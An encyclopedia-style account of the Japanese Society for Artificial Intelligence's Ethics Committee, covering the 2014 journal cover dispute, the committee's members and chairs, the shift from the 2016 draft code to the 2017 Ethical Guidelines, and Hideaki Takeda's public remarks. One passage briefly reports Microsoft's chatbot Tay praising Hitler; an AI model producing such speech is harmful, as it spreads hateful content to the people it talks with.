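# Hideaki Takeda and the Ethics Committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

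## The journal cover dispute and the founding of the committee in 2014

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) is the learned society of AI researchers in Japan. It holds an annual conference and publishes a journal every two months. In 2014 the society set up an Ethics Committee to study and discuss how AI affects society. The committee published a draft code of ethics for researchers in 2016 and a revised version, the Ethical Guidelines, in 2017. It is still active, and JSAI's list of its news includes a message on large generative models from April 2023 and a statement for the society's fortieth anniversary from June 2026.

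Yutaka Matsuo was the committee's chair by September 2015 and still held the post in February 2017. He took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2002, worked as a researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and later became an associate professor at Tokyo, specialising in AI, web mining and the analysis of large data sets. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016), an article by nine committee members, records his argument that Japanese industry could become more competitive by combining deep learning with manufacturing. Hideaki Takeda, another of the nine, is a professor at the National Institute of Informatics, a Japanese research institute for computing, and in 2016 he worked in its Principles of Informatics Research Division.

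The committee was founded in 2014, after a public dispute early that year over the front cover of the society's journal. There is little evidence that the dispute led to the committee's founding, although it concerned how AI researchers present their work to the public and the committee's subject is AI and society.

### A new name and a new cover

For decades the journal was titled *Journal of JSAI* and had plain covers of text and diagrams. In December 2013 the society announced a new name and cover design in *学会誌名の変更と新しい表紙デザインのお知らせ* (2013) ("Notice of the change of the journal's name and the new cover design"). The journal would be called *Artificial Intelligence* (*Jinkō Chinō* in Japanese) from the January 2014 issue.

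The new cover was a drawing of a young woman with a thick cable running into her back. She held a broom and a book and looked straight at the reader. AFP's *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014) described her as attractive and "doe-eyed".

In the preface to the issue, *Announcement on name change and new cover design of the Journal*, Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) gave one reason for the new name, which was to reach a much wider readership. (Satoshi Kurihara was then at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo.) They wrote that AI was in the news, citing IBM's Watson, Siri and matches between computers and professional players of shogi and go. Most people, they reasoned, were at first interested in artificial intelligence but not in JSAI, so the title should lead with artificial intelligence. They also thought the society had perhaps not responded well to the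 AI boom of the 1980s, and they wanted it to do better this time by informing the public properly and helping people understand its research correctly. The society's president, Yamaguchi, agreed at once, and the board of directors and the editorial committee approved the new name with almost no dissent.

The editors crowdsourced the cover through an open competition, which drew about 100 designs in four weeks. The directors, the board of editors and the general public then voted. The drawing of the woman came first by a wide margin with the editors and the public, and second with the directors. Its concept, according to Matsuo and Kurihara, was "artificial intelligence in everyday life", and the picture represented a vacuum cleaner that had become intelligent, so the woman is the appliance and the cable is presumably its power cord.

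The editors had many quieter designs to choose from, and Matsuo and Kurihara admitted in the preface that they had worried whether this one suited a learned journal and what past presidents and current members would think of it. They went ahead because a striking cover would make people pick up the journal. The preface mentions no concern about what the picture might imply about women. The doubts it reports are about the society's dignity in the eyes of its own members, which was not what critics later objected to.

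Matsuo was very likely the journal's chief editor at the time, and Kurihara the deputy. Both signed the preface, but without titles. AFP reported that the society's apology went out under the names of the chief editor and the deputy, both scientists, but named neither. The clearest statement of Matsuo's post comes from a weak source, aramatheydidnt's *Illustrated cover of robotics journal accused of discriminating against women*, a press summary on a LiveJournal community, which calls him head of the journal's editorial board.

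### Objections, defences and the apology

*Ethics and Social Responsibility*, a case study of the affair for researchers in human-computer interaction, dates the start of the public and academic argument to December 2013, when the society made its announcement. Much of the argument took place on Twitter. Foreign press coverage followed in January 2014. A roundup of coverage on SIGCIS, a mailing list on the history of computing, includes an *Asahi Shimbun* report of 9 January on accusations of stereotyping women, and AFP and BBC reports from the next day.

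The best-known critic was Sputniko!, an artist who also taught at the MIT Media Lab. On Twitter she called the picture "too horrible" and remarked on the robot's hollow eyes. She complained that an academic society had put a gynoid (a robot in the form of a woman) doing housework on its cover, with no sense of how the image would look amid international awareness of gender issues. She compared it to an American academic journal putting a black cleaning robot on its cover. The comparison substitutes black people for women, so anyone who would find the American cover insulting, whatever its designer meant by it, has to explain why the Japanese one is different. The picture was also hurtful because it resembled Japanese domestic life, where, AFP noted, housework was still overwhelmingly women's responsibility.

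Hideyuki Hirakawa, a professor of science and technology studies at Osaka University, made a narrower objection, which concerned only where the illustration appeared. He thought it would have been acceptable in a fanzine but not in an academic journal. He argued that a learned society is more public because it gives experts an organisational platform for sharing their research with everyone else.

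The defenders thought the critics were oversensitive. One wrote that "if you are to create an android, the prettier the better". Another held that the matter was one of personal desires, apparently meaning that it was a question of taste and nobody else's business. These remarks come from the summary by aramatheydidnt, which is careless in places (it refers to Sputniko! as a man), so they are better evidence of the kind of thing people said than of how many said it. They address a general objection to pretty androids but not Hirakawa's objection, since Hirakawa had already allowed that the picture might be acceptable elsewhere.

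In the same summary, Matsuo defended the choice by explaining that the design came from an online contest. According to the summary, a woman drew the picture, it beat around a hundred other entries, and the editorial board and the board of directors both chose it. The preface specifies that the directors had ranked it second. An open vote is a fair answer to the suspicion that a few editors had indulged their own tastes, but a weaker answer to Sputniko!, who argued that people in Japan, presumably including the voters, did not see what foreign readers would see.

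The society apologised on Thursday 9 January 2014, a date confirmed by the caption of a press photograph (Tsuno, 2014, *JAPAN-SCIENCE-GENDER*). In a statement on its website, it denied any intention to discriminate against women but conceded that the design could be interpreted as meaning that women should clean. It deeply regretted that, "as a public academic group", it had not considered the matter more carefully. This was close to Hirakawa's position that the fault lay in what a public body had let its cover suggest. In mitigation, the society said that AI has no physical form and is hard to draw, and it promised to keep exploring the difficult question of how a future robot that does everyday tasks should look.

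It did so in the next issue of JSAI's journal, *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 2 (March. 2014)* (2014), which had a special section on the "flaming" of the cover, with an introduction by Kurihara and Matsuo and three articles. Ikeda and Yamasak (2014), in *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design*, approached the dispute from the study of visual representation. Shinobu Ikeda taught in a faculty of letters and her co-author in a faculty of human life and environment, so the editors had gone outside computer science for an analysis of their own cover. Fujio Toriumi, Takeshi Sakaki and Naoki Okazaki mined tweets for opinions about the redesign, and Hirotaka Osawa discussed how designers should give AI human form. Ten months later, Osawa (2015) announced a further renewal of the cover in the journal, in *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"*,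 and summarized the opinions and arguments.

### The founding of the committee

Three accounts by the committee's members date its founding to 2014. Matsuo (2017) gives the year in the statement he issued as chair with the Ethical Guidelines. He repeated it at a public session that May, according to JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017). In their September 2016 article, the nine members wrote that the society started the committee in 2014, ahead of others in Japan. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications began similar discussions in 2015, and the Cabinet Office convened its advisory panel on AI and human society in May 2016.

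Neither of Matsuo's accounts gives a month or names the body that made the decision, and neither does the article's opening account. Because the board of directors approved the journal's new name and later the Ethical Guidelines, it is the body most likely to have created the standing committee. JSAI did not open the committee's website until 6 June 2016. The site's menu included a section on the purpose of the committee's founding.

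That same month, Matsuo explained the committee's reasons in JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), a short set of slides for the annual conference. According to the slides, the committee's mission was to clarify conceptually the good and bad effects of AI on society, share the results with society and discuss them. The slides list Takeda as a member.

Another slide, under a heading about a sense of crisis, gives the committee's reasons for thinking this urgent. The committee thought the ethical problems of AI were very hard because "artificial intelligence" has no clear definition and forecasts of technical progress differ widely. There was also an AI boom, and someone outside the AI community might at any moment issue something like "three laws of AI" without much thought. The phrase echoes Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules meant to keep robots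 from harming people. The committee wanted a proper discussion and did not want AI ethics to become a tool of politics or marketing. It thought this required researchers to understand these circumstances and keep enough of a public voice to be heard. The draft code was one concrete answer, which the committee would present to the public to see whether people thought it right.

The worry about definitions came from the committee's early discussions. At the 2017 session, Matsuo recalled that the committee had begun by discussing what AI ethics was and had found it difficult to agree on that, or even on what AI was.

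His statement of February 2017 is warmer towards the public than the slides, which mainly express the committee's wish to lead the discussion. In the statement, he describes the mission as understanding and reflecting the various voices in society about AI, learning from the public "in earnest" and keeping up a continuous dialogue. He also says that its members' expertise gives the committee a duty to lead the discussion within Japan, at a time when government agencies at home and abroad were holding their own.

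Matsuo and colleagues explain the committee in much the same way. Their account carries some weight because a note describes the article as the largely agreed opinion of all nine committee members, including Takeda. They begin with news that had made AI ethics a popular topic, including a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, Microsoft's chatbot Tay praising Hitler, and fears of mass unemployment. The crash and the chatbot both date from 2016, so they explain why the subject was topical when the article appeared, but not a decision taken in 2014. The members' report of their own discussions is more useful. The experts on the committee mostly dismissed the idea that AI itself would become a danger by rewriting itself beyond human control. Matsuo and colleagues still argue that the AI community should talk with the public about its anxieties, help people understand the technology, and be honest about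 its possibilities and risks. By the time the article appeared, the committee had held public debates at the society's annual conference two years running.

### Whether the cover led to the committee

Matsuo's slides and his 2017 statement attribute the committee's founding to the AI boom, the confusion about what AI is and the need for public dialogue. Neither mentions the journal cover, nor do his recollections at the 2017 session or the members' opening account in 2016.

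This omission is only moderate evidence against a link. All four accounts date from two to three years after the founding and were meant to present the committee's current work. The chair had also signed the preface that introduced the cover, and the committee, which was asking for the public's trust, had little reason to bring up an embarrassing episode again.

There are some reasons to suspect that the two events are connected. Matsuo was at the centre of both. The society admitted in January 2014 that it had not thought carefully enough about what it put before the public, and within the year it had a committee on AI and society. *Ethics and Social Responsibility* concludes from the affair that AI researchers had too little dialogue with the social sciences and humanities, and that this could harm public perception of AI research in the long run. The committee, which had public dialogue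 as its mission and included a science fiction novelist and a science writer, looks like a remedy for that kind of problem. But the paper's abstract, which states this conclusion, does not mention the committee.

Matsuo and Kurihara's preface of January 2014, written before the apology, suggests another explanation. It already contains most of the reasons Matsuo later gave for the committee: a new AI boom was under way, the public had vague expectations, and the society had to explain the field properly and stay at the centre as AI spread. The March 2014 issue had a section on the cover and a much longer one on the Fifth Generation project, Japan's large state computing programme of the 1980s, and its lessons for the future of AI. Editors with these concerns could well have wanted an ethics committee even if nobody had objected to the drawing. The boom would then have caused both the eye-catching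 cover and the committee.

The committee's early agenda fits this explanation better. Matsuo and colleagues sort the field into the risks of AI itself, the ethics of the people who build and use it, its effects on work and education, and questions of law and social norms. None of these headings is about how artists and engineers picture AI, the point at issue in January 2014. The article does touch on the subject under the first heading, where the members note that Hollywood films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* show AI turning against humans, and think that this probably does much to explain why people fear the technology. Another passage concerns a man who fell in love with Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot with a female persona. The members treat the case as a problem of manipulation and of how far to respect human will, and do not discuss there the choice to make the chatbot female.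 Meanwhile, the society had used its journal to follow up on its promise to keep exploring how robots should look, through the special section and Osawa's article.

Only the order of events is established. The dispute began in December 2013, and the society set up the committee at some point in 2014. It is plausible that the cover hastened the decision or helped to persuade the board, but neither the society nor its members make that connection in any of these accounts. If a statement of it exists, it is most likely in the board's papers from 2014 or in the committee's own text on why it was founded.

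## Who sat on the committee and who chaired it

The Ethics Committee first met on 15 December 2014, eleven months after the society apologised for the journal cover. JSAI's list of the committee's meetings gives that date and runs to the twelfth meeting, on 20 July 2017, but does not record who attended. The earliest dated list of members is in the slides that JSAI posted after the annual conference in June 2016. The nine people on that list wrote the September 2016 article.

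### The nine members in 2016

Computer scientists had a narrow majority, according to the biographies that JSAI printed with the article.

| Member | Position in 2016 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | Web mining and deep learning |
| Toyoaki Nishida | Professor, Kyoto University | Conversational informatics; JSAI president, 2010–11 |
| Koichi Hori | Professor, University of Tokyo | Software to support creative work; JSAI president, 2008–09 |
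| Hideaki Takeda | Professor, National Institute of Informatics | Knowledge sharing and the Semantic Web |
| Hiromitsu Hattori | Associate professor, Ritsumeikan University | Multi-agent systems and social simulation |
| Arisa Ema | Lecturer, University of Tokyo | Science and technology studies |
| Satoshi Hase | Novelist | Near-future science fiction, much of it about AI |
| Makoto Shiono | Director, Industrial Growth Platform, a consultancy | Law degrees; corporate strategy and crisis management |
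| Katsue Nagakura | Science writer | Veterinary degree; former reporter for the *Nikkei* newspaper |

Takeda trained as an engineer and received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 1991. He worked at the Norwegian Institute of Technology and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, and became a professor at the National Institute of Informatics in May 2003. From 2006 to 2010 he ran the institute's research and development centre for academic content services. His research included the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data online in a form that software can interpret. His biography does not mention the committee or any work on ethics.

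Hori explained that he had spent his career on AI as a tool for creative people, and became interested in ethics because AI was starting to look like more than a tool. Hase said he began thinking in 2014 about how AI would affect people who do not want society to change.

The members from outside engineering did much of the committee's public work. Ema and Nagakura wrote up the 2016 open discussion for the journal and moderated the one in 2017.

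The mix of professions also suits the article's long discussion of law, in which the members tested legal ideas against how the technology works. Japan's privacy law covers information that can identify a particular person. The members pointed out that whether data can identify someone depends on how good the classifier is, so the scope of the law shifts as software improves. They asked whether people might need a right to have trivial traffic offences overlooked once street cameras can catch every one. The committee had also discussed an "artificial person", a legal status for some AI systems similar to a company's, and the members imagined such systems competing on safety as companies compete on profit. Because all nine signed the article, readers cannot tell which of these ideas came from Shiono, who had studied law, and which from the novelist or the engineers.

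The committee had no philosopher, economist or academic lawyer, although its article covered intellectual property, unemployment and the trolley problem (a thought experiment about killing one person to save several). The members seem to have seen this as a gap, and they ended the article by calling for many more researchers from the humanities and social sciences to join the discussion.

### Founding members and later arrivals

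The June 2016 list does not establish who the founding members were. Ema dates her membership from 2015 to 2022 in her curriculum vitae, so she probably joined after the first meeting. Others among the nine may also have joined late, and anyone who left before June 2016 would not be on the list. Only Matsuo has a documented role in 2014, which his biography gives as the year he became chair.

Takeda could therefore have joined between December 2014 and June 2016. By the time the slides appeared, the committee had met seven or eight times, including three meetings between March and early June 2016, just before it published the draft code. Even if he joined late, he was probably a member for at least some of that work. An article on the committee's activities in the journal's third issue of 2015 had several authors, whose names might narrow the range, but the 2016 article cites it only as by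 Matsuo "and others".

Hattori wrote that the public reaction to the cover had made him interested in the relationship between AI and society, and that he had then started a group on the subject with like-minded people. Ema was also a founder of the group, AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility), which began in 2014. The controversy therefore led at least one member towards the committee's work, which Matsuo's accounts of the founding would not suggest. Hattori's account does not, however, show why the society wanted a committee.

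All nine members took part in the open discussion of 24 May 2017, seven as panellists and Ema and Nagakura as moderators. JSAI's report lists three more panellists: Hiroshi Yamakawa of the internet company Dwango, Satoshi Kurihara, who with Matsuo had introduced the 2014 cover, and Danit Gal of the engineering association IEEE. Gal was a guest, so not every panellist was a committee member. Yamakawa and Kurihara may have been members by then, but the report gives only their employers, and neither was on the membership list a year earlier.

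The membership had changed by June 2019, when a JSAI report described Naoki Asakawa, an IT journalist at the publisher Nikkei BP, as a member. He may have joined in the summer of 2018, when the committee updated its roster.

### Matsuo's term as chair

Matsuo chaired the Ethics Committee from 2014, so probably from its start. According to the biography that gives this date, he chaired the journal's editorial committee in the financial years 2012 and 2013. Japan's 2013 financial year normally runs to March 2014, so he held that post during the cover controversy and became chair of the Ethics Committee within a year of leaving it.

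Matsuo was still chair at the open discussion of May 2017, three months after his statement on the Ethical Guidelines. In her talk there, Ema said the chair would shortly explain the guidelines' unusual article on AI itself, and Matsuo spoke next.

The chair changed at some point in the following fourteen months. On 6 August 2018 JSAI announced on the committee's website that it had added a greeting from the new chair and updated the roster, but the notice does not name the new chair. During this period the committee took part in an online public dialogue run from August 2017 by the AI Initiative, for which Ema was a senior adviser. It also organised a session on AI and security technology around the world for the 2018 annual conference. JSAI posted the report of that session on 3 July, a month before the notice, so at least the planning probably took place under Matsuo.

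### The committee's work from 2019

The committee's work from 2019 onward came after Matsuo's term. The chair who took over in 2018 presumably led the earliest part of that work, but it is not known how long that person served, and there may have been further changes by 2026.

At the annual conference on 4 June 2019, the committee held a session on whether there is freedom in AI research. JSAI's *【開催報告】2019年度人工知能学会全国大会企画セッション「AI研究に自由はあるか？」* (2019) explains that governments, companies and international bodies had by then issued so many guidelines that researchers needed to work out their own position. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN surveyed these documents and found that they increasingly dealt with fairness, accountability and transparency, and less with autonomous AI.

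Takeda moderated the panel and asked the speakers how their fields should balance technical solutions to ethical problems against changes in social institutions. Masaki Suwa of Omron Sinic X, a company research laboratory, argued that both were needed. If AI reduces uncertainty about individuals, he said, insurance could end up excluding the vulnerable, and better technology would not prevent that. Ema thought companies could not achieve fairness through their products alone when society and their own organisations were structurally unfair. Nakagawa described a German view that engineers should design traffic systems in which the trolley problem never arises.

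At the end of the session, Takeda announced that the committee would create an AI ELSI award, named after the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises. It would recognise research papers and social activities that showed deep insight into AI and society or had practical influence. According to JSAI's notices, applications opened on 1 July, and the committee extended the deadline to 13 September, announced the result on 8 November and scheduled the ceremony for 23 November. JSAI invited entries for a second round in August 2021 and a third in January 2025, and reported on the third selection in May 2026.

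The statement on machine learning and fairness, of 9 December 2019, was a joint effort with two other research groups, one from the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology and one from the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers. It declared that machine learning is only a tool to assist human decisions, and that researchers were working on forms of it that could contribute to fairness. The first declaration leaves responsibility with the people who use the tool, which is convenient for the people who make it, but a tool that has learned from biased data can mislead a user who is trying to be fair. The three groups acknowledged their own responsibility to society and proposed a wider discussion with people outside their field.

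More than 300 people, most of them from companies, attended the symposium that followed on 9 January 2020. Takeda spoke at the opening as JSAI's representative, as did one speaker from each of the other two societies. According to JSAI's report, he said it was important to clear up misunderstandings about machine learning, and he introduced the Ethical Guidelines. Toshihiro Kamishima, a researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, then explained how bias gets into data and models. Ema, whom the report describes as a committee member, warned that principles can conflict in practice, for example when a fairer system is less accurate.

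On 15 February 2021 the committee held an online symposium on diversity and inclusion among AI researchers, a subject related to the cover controversy. According to JSAI's *【開催報告】シンポジウム「AI研究コミュニティのダイバーシティ＆インクルージョン」* (2021), Yoji Kiyota, then chair of the journal's editorial committee, planned the symposium. It grew out of a special feature in the journal's September 2020 issue, with seven articles on gender, nationality and the characters designers give AI agents.

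Ema opened the symposium as a committee member, and the speakers focused on the researchers. Takayuki Ito of Ochanomizu University, a women's university in Tokyo, said that men usually make up 80 to 90 per cent of students in computing departments, and that many young women are anxious about studying among so many men. Takako Hashimoto of Chiba University of Commerce said that women made up 13.7 per cent of IEEE members worldwide but 4 per cent in Japan. Mayumi Bono, a colleague of Takeda's at the National Institute of Informatics, spoke about fertility treatment and childbirth during a career of fixed-term posts.

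The committee's next conference session, in 2022, was about AI, creativity and copyright. Ema's membership ended that year. On 25 April 2023 a message on large generative models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, appeared on the committee's website. The committee's public notices then stopped until January 2025, when it reopened the award. In November 2025 it announced a session of its own at JSAI's joint research meeting. Recommendations for the society's fortieth anniversary appeared on the website on 13 June 2026. The titles of the 2023 message and the 2026 recommendations present both as coming from JSAI as a whole. The committee may have drafted them, but the notices do not name an author.

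### Whether Takeda became chair

In 2019 and 2020, Takeda did what one would expect of a chair. Within eighteen months of the change, he moderated the committee's conference session, announced its new award and represented JSAI at a symposium the committee co-hosted. He had also been a member since at least 2016, which would have made him a natural successor to Matsuo.

But none of the records of these events calls him chair. Ema's report of the January 2020 symposium introduces him simply as Hideaki Takeda of JSAI, though she would have known what post he held. This counts somewhat against the idea that he was chair, but the reports are inconsistent about titles. The 2019 report identifies Asakawa as a committee member and Ema only by her university, though she was a member too. The committee also didn't leave public appearances to its chair, since Ema opened the 2021 symposium as an ordinary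 member.

Takeda's later appearances do not settle the matter. On 8 December 2025 he lectured on relations between people and AI at a symposium of the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies. The federation's programme, *社会受容性のあるAIエージェント実現に向けた倫理* (2025), describes him as a professor and research director at the National Institute of Informatics. It gives only university posts for the other two lecturers, so it is poor evidence about any committee role. It also dates from seven years after the change.

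Takeda could therefore plausibly have succeeded Matsuo in 2018, but this is not established. The greeting and roster mentioned in the August 2018 notice would probably settle the question, as would another dated record naming the chair. The menu of JSAI's committee website has entries for both the greeting and the roster. So far, Matsuo is the only chair identified in the evidence, and Takeda is a member who often acted on the committee's behalf.

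## What Takeda has said about the committee's purpose

Takeda spoke most clearly in public about the Ethics Committee's work at the open discussion of 24 May 2017, when an audience member asked whether the society's new Ethical Guidelines restricted research. He answered by describing how the wording had changed since the draft code of June 2016. JSAI published both texts, so readers can check his description.

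### From the draft code to the Ethical Guidelines

The committee wrote the draft code in the first half of 2016 from its own discussions. JSAI issued it with a note that it was a working text for the open discussion at that year's annual conference and not the society's official view. The committee collected comments in the hall and, according to JSAI's notices, posted its replies on 30 June. It also took comments online, and Matsuo wrote that ethics specialists and the society's editorial committee had also commented. The committee produced a revised version in December 2016, and the board of directors approved the final text in February 2017.

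In JSAI's detailed Japanese report of the May session, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論」* (2017), Matsuo recalls that the members struggled to agree, that they received complaints and that the board at one point rejected the guidelines.

Ema told the same session that the guidelines were mainly about research ethics, meaning basic rules of conduct for academics and engineers. The table shows what the nine articles cover and how the Japanese wording of the main obligations changed.

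| Article of the guidelines | Draft code, June 2016 | Ethical Guidelines, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Must eliminate threats to human safety | Strive to eliminate them |
| 2. Laws and regulations | Must respect intellectual property and agreements; must not harm others | The same, with "must respect" extended to laws |
| 3. Privacy | Duty to handle personal information properly | The same duty |
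| 4. Fairness | Do not discriminate | Take care not to discriminate; strive for equal access to AI |
| 5. Safety | No separate article | Keep safety and control in mind; strive to inform and warn users |
| 6. Integrity | Duty to explain technical limits | Explain technical limits |
| 7. Responsibility to society | Must warn of dangers; must act against unjustified misuse | Must warn of dangers; strive to prevent misuse |
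| 8. Dialogue with society | Must make efforts to improve public understanding | Strive to deepen it; learn from society |
| 9. AI itself | No counterpart | AI must be able to follow the guidelines |

Under Article 9, AI must be able to follow the guidelines as JSAI members do before it can become a member or quasi-member of society. Matsuo said the committee included the article to make people ask what that would mean and whether AI could do it. Danit Gal, the guest from the IEEE, worried about a double standard, since people would expect machines to bear a human kind of responsibility before they could.

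The guidelines contain no penalties and no procedure for complaints. In his statement of February 2017, Matsuo wrote that there was no pressing plan for a system to check submitted papers or research projects against them. If most of the public and the members wanted some practical process, the committee would review the guidelines again. For the time being, he wanted the guidelines to start a conversation by stating what he considered obvious, that the society's researchers work for the benefit of the public. He cited Shun Tutiya, a professor on the 2016 panel, who had praised the society for telling a worried public that its researchers were not mad scientists.

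### The exchange on constraint

About half the audience on 24 May 2017 were not members of the society. People sent written comments through an online form before and during the session, and Ema and Nagakura read out the main points. One commenter asked about the committee's purpose and motivation, but no panellist addressed the question directly.

Another commenter mentioned the idea that the committee had started from the cover controversy, and wanted it to clarify its thinking on freedom of expression. Nobody on the panel confirmed or corrected this. In his talk earlier that evening, Matsuo had said that JSAI set up the committee under its previous president, Hitoshi Matsubara, because public attention to AI was growing. An unnamed commenter is a weak source for the committee's origins, but the comment shows that people were linking the committee to the cover by 2017.

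Nagakura then asked whether the guidelines would constrain members' research. Matsuo replied that of course they would not, that JSAI was a free place, and that the guidelines were not meant to constrain anyone. He added that society did need to discuss what researchers may and may not do, and he hoped that following the guidelines would lead people to do research with a good influence on society.

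Takeda supported this answer by pointing to the code's wording. He said the board had, in its discussions, changed "should" (*subeki*) in the draft code to "strive to" (*tsutomeru*). In his view, this difference was important because the guidelines avoided creating duties. Verbs such as "strive" and "bear in mind" showed that the guidelines were not a constraint in the usual sense, but he asked people to understand them as a "constraint" in a positive rather than regulatory sense.

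He did not explain what he meant by a positive constraint. Presumably it was an aim that researchers set themselves, which would affect what they do without anyone having the power to stop them.

Nishida, who spoke next, said that a constraint imposed by an institution is on a different level from a constraint in a person's mind. The committee had written the guidelines partly because it thought researchers should not care only about publishing papers or creating business. He did not expect the guidelines to lead straight to regulation, but he thought guidelines with no constraint at all would not be quite right either.

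Matsuo, Nishida and Takeda all ruled out enforcement, at least for the moment, but differed over what the guidelines should do without it. Matsuo emphasised researchers' freedom and the need for discussion. Nishida wanted the guidelines to weigh on a researcher's conscience. Takeda at first agreed with Matsuo, denying that there was a duty, but ended close to Nishida's position, keeping the word "constraint" and giving it a better meaning. The difference matters because a researcher who thinks only about the next publication could accept Matsuo's answer and change nothing. Nishida had described that attitude as a reason for writing the guidelines.

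The panel returned to the subject when Shiono asked Gal whether *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 138-page IEEE document from December 2016, had binding force. Gal said the short answer was no, but the long answer was yes because the IEEE also sets technical standards, which can bind engineers. JSAI had no comparable plan for its guidelines, so their influence depended on the voluntary commitment that Takeda and Nishida were trying to describe.

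### Takeda's account and the two texts

Takeda's description of the change is not literally accurate. "Should" is fairly rare in the draft code. It occurs in its preamble and Articles 6 and 8, while most of the other obligations are worded more strongly, with "must" or "have a duty to".

The final preamble replaces the draft's statement that researchers "should" act ethically with the stricter "must". The final text also omits two of the draft's provisions. The draft's Article 6 stated that researchers should argue for what they believe to be right when society has mistaken ideas about AI, and its Article 8 stated that they should repair or reduce any harm they cause unintentionally.

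The wording did soften as Takeda described, but mostly where the draft had "must". The clearest example is Article 1, which says that members strive to eliminate threats to human safety, whereas the draft required researchers to eliminate them. The draft's duty to prevent misuse, and its rule that people who expose misuse must not suffer for it, both became things to strive for in Article 7. The change in Article 8 is subtler, because the draft already asked only for effort. It said researchers "must make efforts" to improve public understanding, while the final text describes members as striving to do so and doesn't oblige them to.

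The preamble also supports what Takeda said. The draft was meant to apply to all AI researchers and developers, who would pledge to comply with it. JSAI's final version covers only the society's members, who "bear in mind" that they should use the guidelines to guide their actions. "Bear in mind" was one of the two verbs Takeda mentioned.

But Takeda's claim that the guidelines avoided creating duties is too broad, because several remain. Under Article 2, members must respect laws, intellectual property and agreements, and must not harm others by violating their information or property. Article 3 still uses the word "duty" (*gimu*) for the handling of personal information. Under Article 7, members must warn society about the potential dangers of what they have developed.

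He could reply that the preamble governs everything that follows, so even a "must" is something for members to bear in mind. Researchers also have to obey the law and keep their contracts whatever their learned society thinks, so much of what remains compulsory would be binding anyway. That defence is strong for most of Articles 2 and 3, but weaker for the warning in Article 7, which would require researchers to speak publicly against their own work and which the board still left as a "must". Takeda was answering a question on a panel, and he probably used "should" loosely for all the draft's language of obligation. If so, his account is right about the direction of the changes but overstates how far they went.

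It is harder to tell whether the board was responsible, as Takeda said, because the December 2016 revision came between the two texts. *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, JSAI's official English translation, provides some evidence for his version. It is stricter than the Japanese. In English, members "need to eliminate" threats to safety and are "obliged to explain" technical limits, and both phrases match the draft code better than the final Japanese. The English fairness article also treats AI as a "resource" and the inequality it may bring as new to society, two ideas that appear in the draft but not in the final Japanese article.

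Yet the English version already has nine articles, including the one on AI itself. The simplest explanation is that someone translated an intermediate text, perhaps the December revision, and did not fully update the translation after the last changes. Most of the softening would then have come late, which fits Takeda's recollection that it arose in the board's discussions. The translator might instead have reused an English version of the draft code. In either case, some softening must have come earlier, because the English Article 7 already has members make "efforts" to prevent misuse. Whatever the cause, people who read only the English version will find Takeda's description of the guidelines harder to recognise.

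A change Takeda did not mention shows more about what the committee wanted from the public. The draft had an article on "enlightening society", in which researchers explained AI to the public and corrected people's mistakes about it. In the final text, researchers also learn from society and maintain a dialogue with it. Gal thought this willingness to learn set JSAI apart from other organisations. The final text also fits the mission of public dialogue that Matsuo described in February 2017 much better than the draft did.

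### Building what is possible

Takeda spoke again near the end of the session. Gal, who had helped develop autonomous weapons during military service in Israel, had asked the engineers whether they should build a technology just because they could. Yamakawa thought stopping AI development was almost impossible, and wanted specialists to supply technology that reduced its risks. Kurihara said engineers could not promise to hold back from building a feasible technology, but had to do the work properly and think about how to prevent misuse. Hattori said he would build it too, and that most engineers believe their work improves society.

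Takeda agreed that researchers build what is technically possible. He thought of his own work as neutral or beneficial, but he was sceptical of this as a justification. He said Kurihara's opinion was probably an excuse, because researchers hope their work will improve things but don't know whether it will. The belief he was criticising is closer to what Hattori had just said. His view would apply equally to other technology, such as a new drug or engine. It is also less reassuring than the opening of the guidelines, where people are described as expecting AI to make their lives much richer, although the same passage includes an acknowledgement that misuse could damage the public interest.

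Takeda repeated that the guidelines were not a constraint, but said that if the society were to create one, it might require researchers who develop a new technology to identify its possible effects on society, including the negative ones, and have those risks assessed. He thought the next generation of AI research might need something like this.

Part of the proposal was already in Article 7 of the guidelines, under which members examine the consequences of the AI they develop and must warn society of potential dangers. The assessment was new, and it would give someone a reason to look at the researcher's list of risks and perhaps disagree with it. Takeda did not say who would do the assessment or what would happen to a project that did poorly. Even so, the idea goes further than his earlier answer and further than Matsuo's statement in February that there was no pressing plan to check research.

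Hori, speaking after Takeda, suggested a milder request the society could make of its members. He would never do military research himself, but he pointed out that any technology, even a shogi program, might have a military use. He thought the society could ask researchers to be honest, which meant using their imagination to foresee misuse and trying to prevent it. Takeda's proposal would have given researchers a procedure for doing this and made it easier to tell whether they had thought about misuse or only claimed to.

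There is no sign that the committee adopted the idea. The headlines of JSAI's committee notices from August 2021 to June 2026 include neither a risk assessment for research nor a revision of the guidelines. The AI ELSI award, which Takeda announced in 2019, encourages researchers to think about social effects, but only by rewarding those who choose to do so.

### Later statements

Takeda's later remarks add little about why the committee exists. When he represented JSAI at the January 2020 symposium, he stressed the need to clear up misunderstandings about machine learning. That is closer to the draft code's idea of enlightening society than to the final text's idea of learning from society, but a short opening speech at an event on machine learning is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

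The only known article or interview in which Takeda explains the committee's purpose is the nine members' joint article of 2016. JSAI also announced a greeting from the new chair in August 2018. Such a greeting would normally state the committee's aims, but it would be Takeda's own statement only if he had taken the post.

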